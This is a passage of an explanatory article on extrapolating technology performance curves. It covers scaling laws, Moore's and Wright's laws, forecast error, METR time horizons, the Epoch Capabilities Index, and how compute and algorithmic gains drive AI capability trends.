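# Extrapolating Performance Improvement Curves Beyond Observed Data

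## What a performance curve is and what extending it assumes

A performance curve plots how well a technology works against time, or against some input such as money, computing power or the number of units produced. Engineers began drawing these curves for aircraft in the 1930s and for computer chips in the 1960s, and AI researchers now draw them for language models. Many are smooth over long stretches, so people are tempted to use them for planning. A firm deciding whether to build a factory, or a government deciding how soon to regulate, may have a measure that has improved steadily for years and need to know what it can infer from that about the next few.

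The common method is to fit a formula to the record and calculate its value at a later point. Estimating a value between the first and last observations is interpolation, and measurements on both sides constrain the estimate. Estimating a value past the last observation is extrapolation, which uses the same arithmetic but has no later measurements to constrain the result. A forecaster who extrapolates assumes that whatever produced the record will keep working in the same way.

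### Training runs, historical trends and experience curves

The most tightly controlled curves come from AI training. Researchers train similar models at many different scales and plot each model's loss (its average error in predicting text) against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for these studies, although earlier work had found similar regularities between performance and the amount of data. Its models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and its datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Loss fell along a smooth curve across a hundred-million-fold range of compute. Researchers call a formula fitted to such results a scaling law.

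A historical trend plots the best or most economical product available at each date against the date. In a famous example, Gordon Moore considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spread the cost of the package over more of them, but with too many, too many chips came out faulty. In 1965 the cheapest number was about 50, and it had been doubling roughly every year. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) extended the doubling ten years to predict 65,000 components by 1975, but called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain". AI forecasters plot the same sort of trend with other measures, such as the length of task a system can complete (its time horizon) or a composite of many test scores (the Epoch Capabilities Index).

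An experience curve shows the cost of a product against cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. T. P. Wright described the pattern for aeroplanes in 1936. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis, he measured labour cost averaged over all the aeroplanes built so far. Later writers state the rule for unit costs in general. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) says that cost tends to fall by a constant factor every time cumulative production doubles. If that factor is 0.8, a product that costs $100 after 1,000 units costs $80 after 2,000, $64 after 4,000 and about $51 after 8,000.

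Researchers have far more control over a training curve than over the others. A laboratory that doubts its scaling law can leave its largest run out of the fit, predict that run's result and compare. There is only one historical series of chip densities, and it reflects everything that changed along the way. Moore later credited the rise to better lithography, larger wafers, improved processes and cleverer circuits. Experience curves have the same problem. Lafond and colleagues list economies of scale, input prices and research spending among the factors besides experience that affect costs. Extending such a curve assumes that all these factors will keep driving improvement at the same combined rate.

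### Exponential, power law and logistic

Most of these curves get one of three formulas. The exponential is

y = A·e^(bt)

where t is time and A and b are constants. Equal steps of time multiply y by equal factors, upwards if b is positive and downwards if it is negative. Moore's yearly doubling corresponds to b = 0.69. Taking logarithms gives log y = log A + bt, so an exponential becomes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is an ordinary one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use "Moore's law" in this broad sense, for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time.

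The power law is

y = A·x^(-a)

where x is usually an input such as compute or cumulative production. Here it takes equal multiples of x, rather than equal additions, to change y by the same percentage: each doubling multiplies y by 2^(-a). The experience curve with a factor of 0.8 has a = 0.32. The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found for compute is much smaller, 0.05, so that a doubling of compute lowers the loss by a little over 3%. Since log y = log A − a·log x, a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

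The logistic curve has a ceiling built into it:

y = K / (1 + e^(-b(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, where y reaches half of K and its absolute growth begins to slow. The percentage growth rate is b·(1 − y/K). At 1% of the ceiling, the curve grows at 99% of the rate of a pure exponential, and at 10% it still grows at 90% of that rate. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve looks straight early on and bends over later.

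### What a straight line can hide

A straight line on logarithmic axes shows steady progress in percentage terms. But each step requires more input than the last, which is easy to miss because a jump from 1 to 10 is as wide on the horizontal axis as a jump from 100 to 1,000.

Loss cannot fall below a certain floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose the excess loss, the part above the floor, falls as compute^(-0.05). Halving it means multiplying compute by a factor k for which k^(-0.05) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or 1,048,576. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, state the general rule that when the excess falls as resource^(-a), halving it takes 2^(1/a) times the resource. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss without a floor, but the same arithmetic applies. With their exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters, halving the loss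 takes about 1,500 times as much data or about 9,000 times as many parameters, provided nothing else is the bottleneck.

The first few tenfold steps at an exponent of 0.05 look like this, in arbitrary units:

| Compute | Excess loss | Compute added | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 9 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 90 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 900 | 0.086 |

The four points lie exactly on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes, but the 900 units added in the last step produced less improvement than the 9 units added in the first.

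Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes this complaint about the original 2020 plots, whose axes were stretched until each line ran from corner to corner, although the inputs varied over many orders of magnitude and the loss over only about half of one. It calls this "poor but predictable scaling", but acknowledges that loss may be a poor measure of how useful a model is to people. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3. At an exponent of 0.05, each increase would lower the loss by only 19%, yet the essay calls each jump a very perceptible leap.

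A curve with diminishing returns can still be predictable, but using one plotted against compute to forecast dates requires assuming that someone will keep multiplying the compute. Forethought cites estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year, a pace at which a millionfold increase takes ten years. The essay also cites a threefold yearly saving from better algorithms, which would shorten the wait to about five and a half years. If spending stalls, the predicted improvement arrives later, even though the scaling law still holds.

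### Noise, misjudged parameters and a changed process

An extended curve can miss for three separate reasons: random noise, badly estimated parameters, and a process that changes after the last observation. A simple model from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separates noise from bad estimates. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a fixed average amount μ plus a random shock. A forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The error is then

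τ·(μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

and its expected square is proportional to τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from noise. A jump in material prices shifts the cost off its path, later shocks add to the shifted cost, and no amount of past data can remove the effect. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope. It grows faster because a small slope error throws the forecast off by more the further the line is extended. With five yearly changes of data, the two terms are equal five years out. Twenty years out they are 20 and 80, so uncertainty about the slope makes up four fifths of the expected squared error. With twenty yearly changes of data, the slope term would fall from 80 to 20.

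That formula does not account for changes in the process itself, because its derivation holds μ and the typical size of the shocks fixed. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, lists changes in the economic system first among the reasons forecasts err, ahead of accumulating shocks and sampling error. It also lists models that never matched the economy. Someone extending a curve may find it hard to tell a wrong formula from a changed process. If an apparent exponential was the lower part of a logistic curve, the forecast fails just as it would if the process had changed, even though it has not.

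Moore's line shows how little warning there may be before a trend changes. The 1965 forecast held for ten years. In 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore added newer data that included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips, and cut the expected rate from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. Over the following decade, the old rate would have meant a 1,024-fold increase and the new one a 32-fold increase, so the two forecasts differed by a factor of 32.

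A good fit is evidence about the noise and the parameters, but not about what happens after the record ends. Little scatter around the line suggests that the shocks are small, and a long record with little scatter narrows the range of plausible slopes. But a close fit can mislead even about the parameters, because extra adjustable numbers let a formula fit the random variation in a record as well as its trend. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula from the economist William Nordhaus in which cost falls with both time and cumulative production. It fit past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from their comparison.

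The uncertainty band around a published forecast has similar limits. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) points out that standard time series intervals usually count only random errors and leave out even the uncertainty in the parameters. Zhao and Ren draw a band for loss forecasts that widens with distance from the last training run, but its width assumes that the power law and the floor are right.

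Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their 2020 scaling laws would contradict each other if extended far enough. Under their compute law, the loss falls as compute^(-0.05). Their recipe for efficient training puts most of any extra compute into larger models, so the data grows slowly, and their data law limits how low the loss can go with a given amount of data. Under that recipe, the limit falls only as about compute^(-0.03), so the predicted loss would eventually drop below it, which is impossible. They estimated that this would happen at a little under 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to break down there or earlier, though they had seen no sign of a bend within the measured range. By Forethought's figures, GPT-4 used about 2×10^25 operations, some twenty times the central estimate, so anyone applying the 2020 formulas to models of that size is working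 beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected them to hold.

Reasons to expect a process to continue therefore have to come from outside the fitted series. Farmer and Lafond imagine a sceptic asking, "How do we know that the historical trend will continue?" The question is fair, because the price histories they compare differ widely. Coal has had no long-term price trend in 150 years, the cost of US nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled, and solar modules fell from about $1,910 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond answer with the combined record of 53 technologies, in which trends sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting fails. This is real evidence, but the sample leans towards success. They started with 66 technologies and removed all those, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant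 improvement over their whole record. A technology that improved for a while and then got worse could easily have been removed too.

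## Choosing the performance measure

Prices are easy to put on a curve because statisticians can convert 1956 dollars into 2013 dollars. AI capability has no comparable unit. Researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report the percentage a model gets right. No model can score above 100%, so every such curve has a ceiling set by the test rather than the technology.

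### Why a test score has to flatten

Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly follows a logistic curve in the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the question, and that ability rises by one unit a year. On a benchmark of equally hard questions, the yearly scores could be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The last three gains shrink from 15 points to 7 to 3 because the score is approaching 100%, even though ability is rising as fast as before. A forecaster who saw only the scores from 73% onward might wrongly conclude that progress was dying out.

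Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI*, by the research group Epoch AI. A designer can widen the range of ability a benchmark covers by mixing easy and hard questions, but this makes it less precise at any one level. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with an imaginary test of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the test picks up small differences in ability, but only near that level. Varying their difficulty widely leaves few questions at each level, so the results get noisy.

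A curve meant to be extrapolated many years ahead therefore needs a scale with no upper limit. AI forecasters commonly use two such scales. The time horizon measures performance in human working time, and the Epoch Capabilities Index links many benchmarks, from easier to harder, into one scale.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This measure describes a model by how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks the model can complete. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

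METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

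The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's human time. The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

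t = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

As an example, take h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is roughly what METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in early 2026:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

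With the same h and β = 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours. So two models with equal 50% horizons can differ a good deal in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

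Because the formula uses log t, it treats going from 3 minutes to 30 as the same size of step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to find out how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that flat range between 2023 and early 2025, when METR's estimates went from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the fast growth in those years may have come from how easy that range was to cross, and a forecaster who fits a line through those years will project the same speed onto longer tasks.

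### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI builds its index from 41 benchmarks, using the same kind of curve. It models a score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 73% sits one unit above the benchmark and a model that scores 12% sits two units below it, so they are three units apart. Models that have taken several benchmarks link them together. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a newer model that has taken only the harder test can still get a place on the common scale. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. Psychologists use this method, called item response theory, to put people who sat different exams on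 one scale.

METR's formula has the same structure, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR fixes the difficulties in advance by timing people, while Epoch AI infers them from the models' scores.

The numbers on the index are a convention, like degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. Epoch AI explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A more serious problem is that the spacing between models depends on the assumed shape of the curve. On a logistic curve with α = 1, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are all steps of about one unit. On a Cauchy curve, another S-shape with much thicker tails, the same steps measure about 0.9, 1.6 and 3.8. Both curves rank the models in the same order, but progress looks steady on the first and accelerating on the second. The practical risk is smaller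 than this example suggests, because overlapping benchmarks place most models near the middle of at least one benchmark's curve, and a different curve shape would probably change individual gaps more than the long-term trend. Still, any claim that the index has accelerated, which Epoch AI has tested for, assumes that its units are equal along the whole scale.

Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, but each hour need not represent the same amount of ability. The 50% horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If hours measured ability directly, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone would accept. On the logarithmic axis that METR normally uses, the increase is a little over one doubling, and the long-run trend is a straight line, much like the trend in the ECI.

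The two scales also give similar rates of progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI puts recent progress at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's in-house version of the index gives 16.4 over a somewhat later period, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates imply a doubling every 130 and 111 days, close to what METR measures. The agreement is reassuring, but the scales are not independent. Both rely heavily on coding and reasoning problems that a computer can mark, and benchmark makers wrote many more of these in 2024, just as companies began training models to reason at length.

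*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses the same kind of data but replaces the single scale with four. By mid-2026, models had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge and reasoning and were about level with skilled generalists at agentic work, but human experts still led on the scale labelled fluid intelligence. A forecast of when AI will overtake people therefore depends on which scale the forecaster extends.

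Training loss doesn't depend on test questions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed it, in the form of log-perplexity, as a measure that companies could share. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. Yet METR's horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to over 3.5 hours for GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz attributes most of that period's progress to reasoning and post-training (the further training that follows text prediction), neither of which this loss captures. The figure is also hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently.

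### Running out of hard tasks

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR can measure it only within the range of task lengths in its suite. Version 1.1 of the suite, introduced in early 2026, has 228 tasks. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None takes over 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate would drop to 50%.

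Claude Opus 4.6 reached that region in February 2026. The first estimate was 14.5 hours, with an upper limit of 98 hours, as the newsletter Natural 20 reported in *The scariest chart in AI*. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. The interval still ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The upper limit is so high because METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks at random. Some samples omit most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, which leaves almost nothing to limit the estimate from above. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

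Having found one mistake, METR went through its other choices to see how much they mattered. These are some of its results for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 (the shared-slope figure is worked back from a published percentage change):

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
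| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The nine-hour result gives the model a better record but a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 sometimes failed them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The headline number for day-long tasks therefore depends partly on failures in tasks that take a few minutes. Giving all models the same slope reduces the problem, and of the methods METR compared, it best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

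The private-task result comes from very few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks in RE-Bench, on which people compete to optimise machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of those five, and leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on published solutions, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

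Errors in the human times also affect the horizon. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length someone overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolation also goes outside the data, and METR says it cannot rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

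All of these results lie within the published interval, and METR thinks task selection is a larger source of error than any of its analysis choices. But most of the alternatives shorten the horizon, so 12 hours looks more like the upper part of a reasonable range than the middle.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at around 16 hours, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus rejected the idea that the model had broken the chart, arguing that 50% was an arbitrary and low bar and that the same tasks still had plenty of room to measure progress at 80% or 95%. The model's 80% horizon does fall well inside the range of the tasks, at four hours according to Naam. But METR's reanalysis found that the choice of curve moved the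 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of two, against 1.5 for the 50% horizon, so a stricter bar keeps the estimate within the range of the tasks but makes it depend more on the choice of curve. At 99%, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

METR next looked for harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results on a new suite. Its tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some abilities are still improving exponentially on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the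 designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so extending the range adds to the uncertainty already present in the old suite.

### How the doubling time changed

Forecasters care less about any single horizon than about how fast horizons grow. The change from version 1.0 of the suite to 1.1 is a useful test of this, because METR measured many of the same models twice. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling times, in days, came out as follows:

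| Models included | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (interval 129–211) | 131 (interval 107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The top row is a weak check, because METR reused the oldest models' 1.0 results instead of retesting them. From 2023 on, the new suite shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so that the two versions measure slightly different things.

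A one-fifth reduction in doubling time compounds. Over two years, doubling every 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 21, doubling every 131 days by about 48, and doubling every 89 days by about 300. The choice of starting year therefore matters even more than the choice of suite. METR prefers an exponential to a logistic curve because it sees no sign of slowing, though critics have disputed this.

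Errors in the human times affect the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, including failed human attempts. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, the whole line shifts up and its slope stays the same. At a 131-day doubling time, that shift equals about five months of growth. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

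### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even if measured perfectly, the horizon would describe only how models do on METR's tasks, which critics say are too unlike real jobs. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Witkin also cites differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and ordinary work: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. METR accepts much of this criticism. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

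Since September 2026 there have been figures from real work to compare. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to go through the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents, estimate how long each would take a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, OpenAI reported these success rates for agents working on their own:

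| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. The amount of human help matters too. In OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

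Naam argues from such data that the famous charts are badly misleading. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. The METR horizons estimated from the models' ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected some gap, because experts who know a project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's paid testers, but not one this large. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, so the gap is widening.

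Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecast than its size. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter but double just as fast, they lag by about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's recent rate, and a forecaster could correct for this by making every predicted date that much later. If real-world horizons double more slowly, the forecast's error grows every year.

Putting OpenAI's four percentages into METR's formula, with the two groups treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough check of the growth rate. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months, which is only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. (Naam's figure for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, though it rests on more detailed data and an upward adjustment.) Two groups of tasks are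 very little evidence, and the 80% result is an extrapolation to tasks far shorter than those in either group. But the calculation suggests that Naam's case for slow growth depends heavily on choosing 80%. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing a fair share of short ones.

Some of those failures on short tasks may not be the model's fault, since real requests can be vague or impossible and tools can break. If 15% of requests were impossible to complete, no model could score above 85%, and the 80% horizon would stay short however capable the models became. Naam adjusts for this and reports that the conclusions still hold. Changes in what people delegate are harder to correct for. OpenAI warned that part of its improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial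 ya completan casi la* … (2026). The figures overstate progress if researchers learned to delegate the tasks agents do well, and understate it if they began to delegate harder tasks of the same length.

The gap could plausibly keep growing because of how companies train their models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers, and this works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's older tasks are all of that kind, so performance on them may improve faster than performance on work that only a person can judge. However, METR measured horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, as we would expect if the gap were constant. But those measurements also came from benchmarks, and OpenAI's comparable record of real work covers only a few months.

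## Time or effort as the driver of the curve

After choosing a performance measure, a forecaster must decide whether to plot it against time or against effort, such as units produced, money spent or compute used. Time is more convenient because future dates are already known. To get a date from an effort curve, the forecaster must also predict how effort will grow, which can be the harder problem.

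The choice also reflects a view about why technologies improve. Nagy and colleagues explain that costs fall with time under the generalised version of Moore's law, whatever anyone does about research or production. Wright's law uses cumulative production as a proxy for effort, and assumes that people learn more as they produce more. The two views differ on what a government subsidy for solar panels would achieve. The subsidy would buy more panels either way, but it would make them cheap sooner only if production drives the curve. Decades of price records mostly don't settle which view is right.

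### Why the two laws look alike

Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change in the 1970s, worked out the reason. Let cost follow an experience curve, in units chosen so that cost and cumulative production both start at 1:

cost = x^(-w)

Let cumulative production grow exponentially at rate g:

x = e^(gt)

Substituting the second formula into the first gives

cost = e^(-wgt)

so cost falls exponentially at a rate of w·g a year. An industry that follows Wright's law exactly will also appear to follow Moore's law, for as long as its cumulative production keeps growing at the same rate.

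If w = 0.32, the product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling. With g = 0.30, cost falls at 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096, or about 9.6% a year. If g drops to 0.10, the rate drops to 3.2% a year. The experience curve is unchanged, but a doubling now takes about seven years instead of a little over two. After ten years at the slower rate, a product that began at $100 costs $73, whereas someone extending the old calendar trend would have predicted $38.

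The calendar trend may bend slowly, which makes the change easy to miss. Cumulative production includes everything the industry has ever made, so it keeps growing fast for a while after annual output slows. If the growth of annual output drops overnight from 0.30 to 0.10, the same experience curve gives:

| Years after the slowdown | Growth of cumulative production | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
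| 0 | 0.30 | 9.6% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 3.5% |

With a few years of noisy prices, a forecaster could easily take the first part of this for bad luck.

Nagy and colleagues tested Sahal's argument on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted w directly for each technology and compared it with the value from Sahal's formula, the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of cumulative production. The two values agreed closely. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and annual production rarely fell by much, so the two laws forecast about equally well in hindcasts. The sample contained few industries whose production departed far enough from exponential growth to distinguish the laws.

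Putting time and effort into one formula doesn't separate their effects when effort grows steadily. If cost = e^(-mt)·x^(-w) and x grows at rate g, the total rate of decline is m + w·g. With g = 0.30, a record of 9.6% a year fits m = 0 and w = 0.32, m = 0.096 and w = 0, or any mixture of the two. The Nordhaus formula has this form, which probably explains why it fitted past costs so well and forecast so erratically. Even a clean experience curve would not prove that production lowers costs, since cheaper products also sell better.

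### The inputs behind AI progress

AI forecasters face the same choice between time and effort. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of AI agents from either release date or compute in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Dates are more practical because every released model has one, while companies often keep compute figures secret.

The calendar trends in time horizons and ECI scores come from simultaneous growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency, the amount and quality of data, and research labour. Algorithmic efficiency is usually expressed as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. Part of the effect of data is counted in the efficiency figure, because good data lets a model reach the same score with less compute. Researchers raise scores indirectly by finding better algorithms,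 and they need compute for experiments to do so.

Forethought cited annual growth of fourfold in training compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts many benchmarks on a common scale, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. With that estimate, "effective compute", the product of the two inputs, would grow 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. If equal multiples of effective compute add equal numbers of points to a capability index, algorithms account for ln 6 / ln 24, or 56%, of the index's gain. With the threefold figure, their share is 44%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts it higher, at perhaps 60% or 80%.

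If 56% of the gains are attributed to better algorithms, an index that gains 14 points a year would still gain about 8 without growth in training compute. That assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same pace, which is doubtful if the experiments used to develop them also need more compute.

The efficiency estimates are unreliable. Suppose a company reaches some score with a wasteful run of 10^26 operations, and a competitor matches it a year later with 10^25. The measured gain is tenfold, but part of that gain only reflects the first company's waste. Estimates can therefore change a lot depending on which models they include.

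A change in the inputs can bend a calendar trend upwards as well as downwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024, and notes a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. Both roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI cautions that companies changed several things within a few months. They also gave models more compute to use while answering, so the record is not enough to identify which change mattered most. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on those conditions. The acceleration may therefore have been limited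 to the kinds of work that companies had put more effort into.

### If compute growth slows

*METR Time Horizons* cites work by Whitfill and colleagues in which compute and time horizons both grew three- to fourfold a year. These rates are consistent with horizons being proportional to compute, in which case slower growth in compute would mean equally slower growth in horizons. But both series are exponential, so Sahal's problem applies here too. Algorithms were also improving over the same years, and the similar growth rates do not show whether they would keep improving if compute growth slowed.

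The answer makes a large difference. Suppose compute has been growing 3.5-fold a year and slows to 1.5-fold. The last column below gives the time for the 50% horizon to go from 12 hours to 167, roughly a month of full-time work:

| Compute growth | Algorithms | Doubling time | 12 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | Unchanged | 6.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 1.5-fold | Still sixfold a year | 9.2 months | 2.9 years |
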